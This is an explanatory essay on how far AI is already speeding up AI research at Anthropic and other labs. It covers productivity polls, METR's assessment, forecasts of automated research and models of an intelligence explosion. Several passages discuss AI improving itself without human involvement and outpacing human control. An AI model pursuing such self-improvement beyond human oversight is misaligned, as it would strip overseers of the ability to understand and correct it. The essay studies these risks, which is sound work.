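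Anthropic's staff have reported increasing productivity gains from AI. In an internal poll, they put the gain from Mythos Preview at fourfold. Users of Mythos 5 later reported a gain of about sixfold, and by October users of the strongest internal model reported about twelvefold. These figures come from informal Slack polls that respondents answered with little effort.

METR had already criticised a more formal staff survey, which Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report to argue that its models could not yet automate research. METR objected to the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". The same caution applies to the 2026 Slack polls, even though they support a claim of rapid change and the survey supported a claim of low risk.

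It is also unclear what a fourfold gain means. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict reading, under which the company would be equally happy if it lost all its AI tools but every employee could do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. The post considers a gain of that size very unlikely. An employee answering a Slack poll may mean something much looser, such as that code that used to take a day to write now takes two hours.

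People also misjudge their own speed. In a randomised trial that METR published in July 2025, 16 experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools, yet afterwards they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The trial did not measure the effect of today's tools, which are several generations newer. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes newer data on how AI accelerates developers. The gap between belief and measurement in the 2025 trial still matters, because a poll records only what people believe.

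METR's May survey (2026) shows one reason for such gaps. The typical participant reported working three times as fast with AI, but said that AI had multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2, depending on how METR asked. Some of the saved time goes into work that people would not have bothered to do before, such as a nicer chart or an extra test. In the same survey, participants estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 in March 2027. METR gives reasons to doubt that the gains are this large, but the rise over time is harder to dismiss.

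Kwa used Anthropic's code output to estimate the speedup without relying on anyone's memory. He started from the eightfold rise in code per engineer, and every economic model he tried gave researchers more than a twofold gain from coding agents alone. This assumes that a line of code today is as good and as concise as one written before 2025. If agents write longer code for the same job, the gain is smaller. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with him, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

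Together, these measures are strong evidence that AI gives Anthropic's researchers noticeable help, but the size of the gain is very uncertain. Individual gains of twofold and twelvefold are both compatible with some of the evidence.

### Why a twelvefold gain can mean only a doubling

A twelvefold gain for staff can fit with a doubled pace for the company, just as coding ten times faster saves an engineer less than half of the week. If AI makes a share *p* of a project *k* times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, the overall speed-up is

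S = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. For example, suppose AI speeds up work that takes 60% of a project's time (*p* = 0.6) by a factor of 12 (*k* = 12). That part shrinks from 0.6 to 0.05 of the original project time, while the other 0.4, which AI does not speed up and which includes waiting for experiments, stays the same. The project then takes 0.45 of the original time, a speed-up of about 2.2. Nobody has published a measurement of *p*, so the example shows only that the two figures can be consistent.

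In this example, further gains on the helped part soon add little to the overall speedup. If *k* rises from 6 to 12, S rises only from 2.0 to 2.2. Staff could therefore report that their own gain had doubled in a few months while the company's pace hardly changed. Even if AI did the helped part instantly, S would reach only 2.5. To go further, the company would have to raise *p* by using AI to shorten steps it doesn't yet speed up.

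The formula also applies to the 26% of research that Claude leads. If Claude did that share instantly and gave no help with the rest, S would be 1/0.74, or about 1.35. AI-led work alone therefore could not double the pace, and most of that gain would have to come from help with work that people still lead. This agrees with what Anthropic's researchers told METR.

*My picture of the present in AI* starts from a 1.6-fold speed-up in engineering, far below what Anthropic's staff now report, and concludes that overall AI progress is only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The gain shrinks because engineering is only part of research and experiments take computing power. It shrinks further because better algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of AI progress, with the rest coming from larger training runs and more data.

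Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, runs the calculation in the opposite direction and asks how much faster researchers would have to work for overall progress to double. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

1. Training compute is not growing any faster than before, so better algorithms must supply all the extra progress. If algorithms normally account for 60% of progress, doubling the total means going from 0.6 to 1.6, which is about 2.7 times as fast. Cotra allows a range of 2 to 3.
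2. Better algorithms need both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that with a fixed amount of computing power for experiments, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour. For discovery to go 2 to 3 times as fast, labour has to increase by a factor of 4 to 9.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Each new improvement then takes more work, and the gain from AI has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra guesses that the necessary gain is about tenfold.

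Cotra notes that her estimate of a tenfold gain is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff report. By tenfold she means that each researcher does ten days of thinking, reading and typing in one. That is worth more than having ten times as many employees, since a team of ten rarely does ten times the work of one person. The match is weak evidence, because she considers much higher or lower values plausible and her calculation starts from METR's doubling. If the true acceleration is closer to 1.4, the same reasoning requires a far smaller gain from AI, and the staff polls look inflated.

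The two approaches give similar results for the gains people report today, but differ sharply for larger ones. The table applies both to a range of personal gains. The middle column uses the share formula with *p* = 0.6. The right-hand column uses Cotra's square-root rule and assumes algorithms make up 60% of progress, but leaves out her third step. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Personal gain from AI | Overall speed-up, share formula | Overall speed-up, square-root rule |
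|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 12 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 6.4 |

The share formula puts a ceiling on the speedup because it treats the steps AI doesn't help with as fixed. The square-root rule has no ceiling because it lets extra labour partly make up for scarce computing power. For example, a researcher with more time can design a smaller experiment that answers the same question, or drop a bad idea before using any computing power on it. It isn't possible to tell from today's figures which formula is closer to the truth, since both are consistent with a company whose pace has roughly doubled.

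METR examined whether limits in algorithms, training compute, computing power for experiments or data would prevent Anthropic from making further progress in the next 12 months, and saw no convincing evidence that any of them would. It has little confidence in this finding because its view of the limits changed several times as it received more detailed information. METR's analysis of these limits is among the material that Anthropic removed.

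## When AI could automate most AI research

Forecasts of when AI will automate AI research, or reach a similar-sounding milestone, range from early 2027 to 2050. They differ partly because they refer to different events. Some also predate METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026.

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and then far surpasses people during 2027. Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts back towards that scenario in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Roughly, a company has reached this milestone when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

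Paul Christiano helped invent a standard method of training models on human feedback and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he predicts much faster gains within a year or two as AI starts to automate AI research. Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting.

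OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher that can advance both AI capabilities and safety by March 2028, and says it is "making strong progress", according to The Indian Express. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave roughly 60% odds that an AI would build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028, The Decoder reported.

The latest dates come from broader groups. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records. The website Metaculus combines its users' forecasts. FutureSearch (2026), a company that generates forecasts with AI, has estimated when Google DeepMind might report crossing its own thresholds for automated research.

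| Forecaster | Date | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably during 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Zvi | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | AI researcher that can advance AI capabilities and safety | Target of March 2028, no probability |
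| Jack Clark | May 2026 | AI builds its successor with no human involvement | About 30% by 2027, roughly 60% by the end of 2028 |
| FutureSearch | October 2026 | Google DeepMind reports crossing a threshold for AI research | About 31% before the end of 2027 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | AI better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, if it happens before 2100 |

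### Different events behind the dates

The Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires AI to outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, so a single occupation where AI lags could delay the date by years. Metaculus's "first general AI system" must be able to control a robot that assembles a model car. But the highest-stakes claim depends on AI greatly speeding up AI research, which could happen while AI is still bad at legal work and unable to assemble anything.

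A median of 2050 for general AI is therefore compatible with a large speed-up of AI research in 2027. The median is also conditional on general AI arriving before 2100, which the typical panellist considers 80% likely, so the panel's overall probability of general AI by 2050 is roughly 40%.

Late forecasts for general AI are still somewhat informative. People who expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and thought it would quickly make AI better at everything else, would hardly forecast general AI for 2050, so most panellists must doubt at least one of those steps. But they answered before METR's report, and their dates alone don't show which step they doubt.

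The forecasts by Lifland and colleagues, Clark and OpenAI are about AI research itself and bear directly on the highest-stakes claim, but they concern a more advanced stage of automation than the claim requires. People still lead most of the research at Anthropic, yet METR estimates that the company's pace has already about doubled. The forecast about Google DeepMind is closer to what the claim requires, because the company has separate thresholds for accelerating and automating AI research. Its documentation for Gemini 4 Argon, a model it announced in September, lists both as not reached. However, the forecast depends on what the company chooses to report as well as on what its models can do.

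Forecasters can disagree about whether a milestone has been reached even after a company announces it. In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". FutureSearch gave only a 43% chance that this met the milestone in its forecasting question, which required an "autonomous" system.

### Extrapolating the length of tasks

Many forecasts start from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs. The horizon at an 80% success rate rose from a few seconds in early 2020 to four hours for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, according to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* by Ramez Naam, a technology writer who criticizes these forecasts.

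To turn the trend into a date, a forecaster chooses a task length that would count as automation and calculates how many doublings it takes to reach it. Going from four hours to a working year of about 2,000 hours takes nine doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, that takes three years, until early 2029. If it doubles every five and a half months, it takes just over four years, until 2030. Requiring three working years instead of one adds about 1.6 doublings, or six months at the faster rate.

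The AI Futures Project has changed both of these assumptions. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought forward the forecast date for an "automated coder", the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, which newer measurements supported, and the required task length from three years to one, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, impressed him. The second change is a judgement that nobody can check against data until a company has automated its coding.

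By August the team had become more critical of the method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge that nobody knows how long a task an AI must be able to complete to count as an automated coder, or whether any finite length would be enough. Forecasters also disagree strongly about whether task length will double faster as models improve, and this alone can move the forecast date by years.

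The acceleration measured at Anthropic would shorten this timeline. Naam cites a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At 15 points a year, the horizon doubles every four months, and the nine doublings take three years. At 29 points a year, Anthropic's recent pace on its own version of the index, the horizon would double about every two months, and the nine doublings would take a year and a half. The rule comes from models that METR has already tested, and it may not hold for much longer tasks.

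### Extrapolating coding gains and revenue

Lifland and colleagues prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers. They subtract one from the speedup factor, because a factor of one means no help, and estimate how quickly the remainder doubles. For example, if engineers work twice as fast with AI, the remainder is one. If it doubles every four months, it reaches eight after a year, and engineers then work nine times as fast. They continue the curve until the speedup is as large as an automated coder would provide.

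This avoids guessing a task length, but it requires a reliable figure for today's gain, and programmers are poor judges of their own speed. In November the team applied a similar method to the gains that Anthropic's staff report, and forecast a superhuman AI researcher in mid-2028. They warn that the self-reports may be too high, but also that assuming steady exponential growth may be too cautious.

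Revenue is a less direct measure. Customers pay more for AI that does more valuable work, so a forecaster can treat sales as a sign of usefulness and extend the trend. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) calculates that frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In 2026 it was growing at an eightfold annual rate.

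This apparent acceleration could happen without any company growing faster than before. Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimates that OpenAI's revenue grows three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. If OpenAI grows 3.5-fold, their combined revenue grows 4.8-fold when Anthropic starts with a fifth of it and almost sevenfold when Anthropic starts with half. Competition can also push prices well below the value of the work. And sales mostly reflect how useful AI is to customers, whose needs differ from those of an AI research team.

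### Working back from METR's report

Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's assessment that AI makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as before. Under their August model, the chance of an effect this large by November was less than 4%, even with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive.

They then dated the superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

| Method | Date | Main weakness |
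|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 | Assumes the recent pace simply continues |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 | Anthropic's own models rated the tasks |
| Extend the rise in research speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 | The date depends on when the speed-up began |
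| Keep only the runs of their August model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 | Relies on runs that the model had considered very unlikely |

The dates agree fairly well, but the methods are not independent. All of them rely on data from Anthropic, and METR's estimate is the largest reason for the team's new forecast. If AI's effect is smaller than METR estimates, several of these dates would be later.

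February 2027 is the least convincing date. The August model simulates many possible futures, and the team kept only those in which AI's effect had reached 1.7 by November 2026. In the typical remaining future, AI already matched a median human researcher's taste by September. That is hard to reconcile with Claude's weakness, as of June, at choosing what to work on. The model's estimate of taste is high because progress is fast in these futures, but fast progress may have another cause. The team also found that the date moves later if it assumes AI's effect was only 1.2 in May.

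The AI Futures Project's forecasts have also moved by years in both directions. Its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) predicted full coding automation three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. One important reason was that the group had come to expect less help from AI before full automation. METR then found that this help was unexpectedly large. After METR's report, Eli Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027, according to Zvi.

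Other careful observers were surprised too. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Toby Ord's reading of the public scores would put AI's contribution at about 1.3 times, near the top of that range. So whether late 2026 was a shock or roughly what Greenblatt expected depends on how much one trusts METR's redacted evidence.

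### Asking experts

Surveys can account for factors that trend lines omit, such as political delays, but people tend to adjust their views slowly. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the past 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public were furthest off and always underestimated progress. AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

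This record is only a moderate reason to discount the Forecasting Research Institute's late dates. Todd's test covers 18 months in which AI improved quickly, and forecasters who underestimated progress in that period may overestimate it in the next. His rule for company leaders also suggests treating OpenAI's March 2028 date as early.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from frontier developers, universities, other companies and nonprofits in August and September 2025. Twenty of them ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The idea that it would amplify other risks came up in 18 interviews, and the fear that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it came up in 17.

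Seventeen participants described a similar path, in which AI first helps researchers work faster, then carries out parts of projects under human direction, and finally runs whole research cycles. They disagreed about how long this would take and what it would require. Most researchers at frontier developers thought steady improvements would be enough, while academics more often expected obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome. One frontier researcher said he would watch for models that could handle 40-hour tasks, which he thought might be five doublings in task length away. At four months per doubling, that would be around spring 2027.

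A doctoral student in the study expected AI to find substantially more efficient ways of training models within a year or two, but doubted that current language models could come up with an idea that changes the whole field. His doubt alone might make him seem sceptical of the highest-stakes claim, but the efficiency gains he expected could be enough to speed up AI research.

Field and colleagues state in their summary that 17 of the 25 researchers expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve such models for internal use. Their more detailed count is lower. Of the 20 who took a clear position, half expected companies to keep the models internal, a fifth expected public release, and the rest thought it would depend on the circumstances. Those who expected internal use mostly cited competition and scarce computing power, and those who expected release cited the need for revenue.

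These numbers are weak evidence about the field as a whole. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers to be interviewed and only 25 agreed, some of them through personal contacts, so people already interested in the subject may be overrepresented. Employees of frontier developers see progress first-hand, but they also work for companies that benefit from high expectations. The interviews took place before Anthropic's scores began to rise faster, and some participants may since have changed their minds.

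### The AI Security Institute's letter

The most prominent official warning so far came from Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. Its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote that recursive self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months" in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), published on 30 November. The quotation is reported in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

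Inc. Russia (2026) reports that the directors think automated research could speed up AI progress considerably as early as 2027. They call this an assumption and say they don't know when the acceleration will come or how large it will be. It could be slowed by shortages of computing power or new training data, or because AI systems can't interpret ambiguous results by themselves. Burnham read their conclusion to a parliamentary committee, including the caveat "though remain highly uncertain".

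The directors drew on three years of the institute's own research and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent organisations. Much of the evidence on automation comes from the developers' own assessments, including Anthropic's figure of 26% for the share of research that Claude leads. At OpenAI, the average researcher now directs agents that do the equivalent of nearly six eight-hour working days every day, up from about half a working day at the start of the year. This is a roughly twelvefold rise in the amount of agent work, but it doesn't show how much of that work was useful.

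The letter therefore adds little evidence about dates. It is useful because a government body with no AI products to sell examined the companies' data and considered 2027 a realistic possibility. The directors gave no probability, so the letter does not support the claim that automation in 2027 is likely.

### Reasons to expect later dates

Naam's main objection is that AI is less reliable at real work than test scores suggest. OpenAI and Google have published data on how often AI succeeds at tasks inside their companies. From this data, he calculates that at an 80% success rate Google's models can handle tasks of about nine minutes and OpenAI's about 16 minutes, after allowing for ambiguous instructions and broken tools. The task lengths that forecasters infer from test scores are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Test tasks need clear outcomes so that a computer can mark them,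 but in real research the instructions are vague and a correct answer is often hard to recognise.

An AI agent that succeeds at most short tasks can still fail at a full day's work. An eight-hour day contains 30 tasks of 16 minutes. If each succeeds 80% of the time and one failure ruins the day, the chance of a good day is 0.8^30, or about 0.1%. If the agent can recognise each failure and try once more, the chance rises to 29%, and with two more tries to 79%. The result therefore depends heavily on whether AI can tell that its work has gone wrong. Some of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed saw the same problem in choosing ideas. They thought AI can produce many ideas but struggles to separate good ones from bad.

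If task length doubles every four months, the 33-fold gap would close in about 20 months, because it is only about five doublings. Part of the gap may come from METR measuring tasks by the time a generally skilled programmer needs, since a specialist may be up to ten times as fast. If that accounts for a full factor of ten, fewer than two doublings remain, which would take about seven months.

Naam's more serious point is that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. Slower growth would delay automation far more than a low starting point would. Five months is a short period, though, and researchers may give agents messier tasks as they come to trust them, which would hold the measured horizon down while the models improved. Naam also has no comparable data from Anthropic, the source of the best evidence for fast progress. His evidence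 for slow progress comes from OpenAI and Google, so both sets of evidence could be accurate if Anthropic is ahead.

Many sceptics also doubt that AI will soon be good at choosing research problems. In 15 of Field and colleagues' interviews, participants separated coming up with good ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the first to be harder for AI. The doctoral student argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, while machine learning models tend to learn what is typical. Even experts with decades of experience struggle to spot the valuable ideas.

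AI might make up for weak judgement by testing more ideas. If one idea in 20 is good, testing five gives about a 23% chance of trying at least one good one, and testing 50 gives about a 92% chance. But each test uses computing power, so this approach works best for ideas that a small experiment can settle, and poorly for changes whose benefits appear only in a very large model. Weak judgement would therefore slow automated research without stopping it, and would matter more as computing power became scarcer.

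Computing power came up as a limit in 11 of the 25 interviews, and running agents is already expensive. According to the British letter, by September OpenAI's use of agents, at the prices customers pay, would have cost about twice as much as its researchers' pay, excluding stock awards. If agent use rose twelvefold again at the same prices, it would cost about 24 times their pay.

Using AI agents for research may still be good value. One interviewee suggested that $100,000 of computing power might replace $1 million in researchers' salaries, and running its own models costs an AI company less than its list prices. The supply of computing power is also a constraint, because agents take up capacity that a company could otherwise use for experiments, training or serving paying customers.

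According to Naam's summary of their analysis, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the recent acceleration. If they are right, today's pace will last only as long as that spending keeps rising. METR disagrees, at least for Anthropic, and is confident that the company's training compute did not start growing faster.

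Fist, Khan and colleagues take a position between the two camps in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They accept that the evidence supports rapid progress towards full automation of AI research. They are less sure how much that automation would speed up improvements in AI, since a company could automate most of its research and still find each new advance harder to reach than the last.

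## Whether faster AI research would feed on itself

Automated AI research would keep accelerating only if each improvement added enough research capacity to more than offset the extra difficulty of the next one. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that once a machine could design better machines, an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Economists have since modelled this feedback loop and found that it could also die out.

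Most forecasters hold the stock of chips fixed and ask how far software alone could go, because they expect that any intelligence explosion would happen too quickly for new chips to contribute much.

### A simple model of the loop

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, explain the mechanism with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two months and two papers, AI software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months to write them. If the doubling after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress is slowing because each doubling takes longer than the last.

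If instead the second doubling takes only three papers and the third four and a half, the first three doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and about 1.1 months. If that pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months, though real software would reach some limit first. The tipping point between the two cases is where each doubling takes exactly twice as much research as the one before. Twice as many researchers are there to do it, so each doubling takes the same amount of time.

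Eth and Davidson capture this with one number, the returns to software research, or *r*. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. To double efficiency once, cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the last. Once AI does all the research, twice as many researchers share that work. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the last. In continuous form, software efficiency *A* grows as

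d*A*/d*t* = *c* · *A*^(2 − 1/*r*)

where *c* sets the starting speed. At *r* = 1 the exponent is 1 and growth is an ordinary exponential. Above that, growth keeps speeding up.

The table assumes that the first doubling after full automation takes four months.

| *r* | Each doubling compared with the last | Growth after one year | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 5-fold | 214 months |
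| 1 | The same | 8-fold | 40 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 11-fold | 25 months |
| 3 | 37% shorter | Runs to the physical limit | 11 months |

Whether *r* is slightly above or below 1 makes little difference in the first year. The starting speed matters more. Eth and Davidson calculate that if the first doubling took three days and *r* were 0.9, efficiency would double about 30 times in the first year, compared with roughly six doublings a year in AI capacity now. That year could therefore be dangerous even if the feedback loop eventually dies out.

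These figures also assume that ten AI researchers achieve as much in one month as one achieves in ten months. Parallel researchers usually duplicate some of each other's work, which brings both accelerating and slowing progress closer to exponential growth. If doubling the number of researchers raised the rate of research by only 41%, with *r* unchanged, ten doublings would take about 31 months at *r* = 1.2 and 85 months at *r* = 0.7.

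### Estimates of *r*

Nobody can observe *r* under full automation yet, so Forethought and others estimate it from years when people did the research, dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Eth and Davidson collected several such estimates, most of them by Epoch AI. Tadepalli (2026), the economist who checked METR's result against public data, has since added his own estimate and compared it with others in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

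| Where efficiency was measured | Central estimate of *r* | Range | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | Eth and Davidson |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 | Both |
| Reinforcement learning, by data needed | 1.6 | Not given | Eth and Davidson |
| Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 | Not given | Eth and Davidson |
| Linear programming, a method of optimisation | 1.1 | Not given | Eth and Davidson |
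| Algorithms in general | About 4 | Very rough | Eth and Davidson |
| Language models | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 | Tadepalli |
| Cost of running language models, pooled with training data | 1.1 | 0.45–2.5 | Tadepalli |

Eth and Davidson's best guess for AI is about 1 to 4. They start from the figure for image recognition and adjust it upwards, perhaps doubling it for improvements that developers make after the main training run and perhaps doubling it again for new abilities that efficiency figures don't capture. Both adjustments are guesses, and together they could be as large as the measured number. According to Tadepalli, a later Forethought paper by Davidson and Thomas Houlden on the speed and size of an explosion uses a lower central estimate of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. In the simple model, with a first doubling of four months, ten doublings take about ten months at the top of that range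 and thousands of years at the bottom.

Eth and Davidson also expect *r* to fall, because software on a fixed set of chips must approach some physical limit, where *r* would be zero. They doubt that the limit is close, since by rough estimates developers already train models with about a hundred times as many operations as a human brain performs between birth and adulthood. If *r* is falling, then the sooner AI automates research, the more likely *r* is to still be above 1 when it does, so people who expect early automation have a reason to expect a faster takeoff too.

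Tadepalli objects to combining AI's capability and efficiency at research into one number. The standard model treats a large enough crowd of weak researchers as equal to a strong one, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli defines capability as the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency as how much research a given amount of computing power yields on those tasks. Improving efficiency alone leaves progress limited by the tasks that still need people, while improving capability alone spreads a fixed population of AI researchers over more and more tasks.

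An explosion in his model therefore requires returns above 1 for both capability and efficiency. He estimates returns of 3.45 for capability (95% range 0.6 to 8.2), based on the growth of METR's time horizon and the spread of task lengths in METR's tests. For efficiency he estimates 1.07, because efficiency has grown only slightly faster (about 2.5-fold a year) than research staff at frontier developers (about 2.4-fold). When he varied all the inputs within their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of the simulations. This is the share of outcomes from ranges he chose to cover the published evidence, and he stresses that it is not the probability of an explosion.

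His more useful result is that knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%. Existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of about ten. The model leaves out computing power for experiments, which may be the strongest reason to doubt an explosion. It also leaves out AI that chooses research directions better than any person could, which would make an explosion more likely.

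### The compute bottleneck

All the historical estimates come from years when developers' computing power grew quickly. More chips let researchers run more and larger experiments, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from the added chips. With a fixed stock of chips, *r* could be much lower.

How much lower depends on whether extra thinking can replace experiments. Economists describe this with a production function, a formula that turns inputs into output. Let *L* be research labour, *K* computing power for experiments and *Y* research output:

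*Y* = (½·*L*^ρ + ½·*K*^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes *Y* = 2*LK*/(*L* + *K*). If computing power stays at 1 and labour grows without limit, output approaches 2, so unlimited researchers would only double the pace of research. With computing power at 1, the formula is the same as the earlier share formula for a project in which AI speeds up half of the work. Cotra's square-root rule is the case σ = 1.

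| Research labour, with computing power fixed | σ = 0.5 (poor substitutes) | σ = 1 | σ = 2 (good substitutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 10 times | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |

The formulas diverge only for large increases in labour, so experience with small changes in staff gives little guidance about a thousandfold change. In the left-hand column, adding AI researchers beyond the first ten or so does almost nothing, so more AI labour cannot keep the loop going. An explosion would then require each discovery to make the next so much easier that a human staff of constant size could have set it off. Whitfill and Wu (2025) consider this fairly implausible in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

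Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ using 27 company-years of data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became far cheaper relative to researchers over that period. If the two are good substitutes, companies should have shifted their research heavily towards computing power, and they did. The resulting estimate of σ is 2.58, which is consistent with an intelligence explosion.

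A second estimate from the same spending data changes one assumption. As flagship models grow, useful experiments may have to grow with them, so the relevant input may be the number of experiments near the flagship model's size. The cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies kept paying for them. On this reading σ is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and more researchers achieve nothing without more experiments. The data therefore give opposite answers depending on what counts as an experiment.

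The data are too weak to show which of the two results is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing power, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that only 10% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development that year went to final training runs. The ratio would not matter if it had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. The favourable result also depends on how computing prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used a different method, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly below the threshold of 1. In the unfavourable result, σ stayed close to zero or below it in every check.

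Eth and Davidson reply to the bottleneck argument that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a company can run more experiments each year on the same chips. But better algorithms also let the company train a stronger flagship model on those chips. If experiments have to scale up with the flagship, as in Whitfill and Wu's second model, the company can't run any more of them than before.

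The dispute therefore depends on how much small experiments reveal about large models. OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power, which supports Eth and Davidson's view. They add that abundant AI labour could find bugs before an experiment starts, stop it once the result is clear, and move research towards methods that need little computing power. But a fixed thousandfold reduction in computing power only raises the starting level, and AI would have to get steadily better at learning from small experiments to keep the loop going.

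One finding about past algorithms counts against the software loop. Gundlach and colleagues, whose results Tadepalli uses, accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency between 2012 and 2023. All but a factor of 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training. If only that factor of 2.6 were available on a fixed stock of chips, *r* would be about 0.1 and the loop would die out almost immediately. However, developers were scaling up training throughout the period, so they had good reason to look for algorithms that suited large runs. With a fixed stock of chips, they might look for other kinds and find them.

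Training time is a separate obstacle because a new generation of models can take months to train. Developers can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the run. With a fourfold gain, for example, they could train a model with twice the effective computing power in half the time. Each generation would improve less but arrive sooner.

In practice the number of chips is not fixed, because better models bring in revenue that buys more. Total AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. The loop from revenue to chips is slower than the software loop and faces physical and political limits. For example, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. But METR found no convincing evidence that computing power would constrain Anthropic over the next 12 months, so the software loop may not have to keep going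 on a fixed number of chips for some time.

### How strong the loop is now

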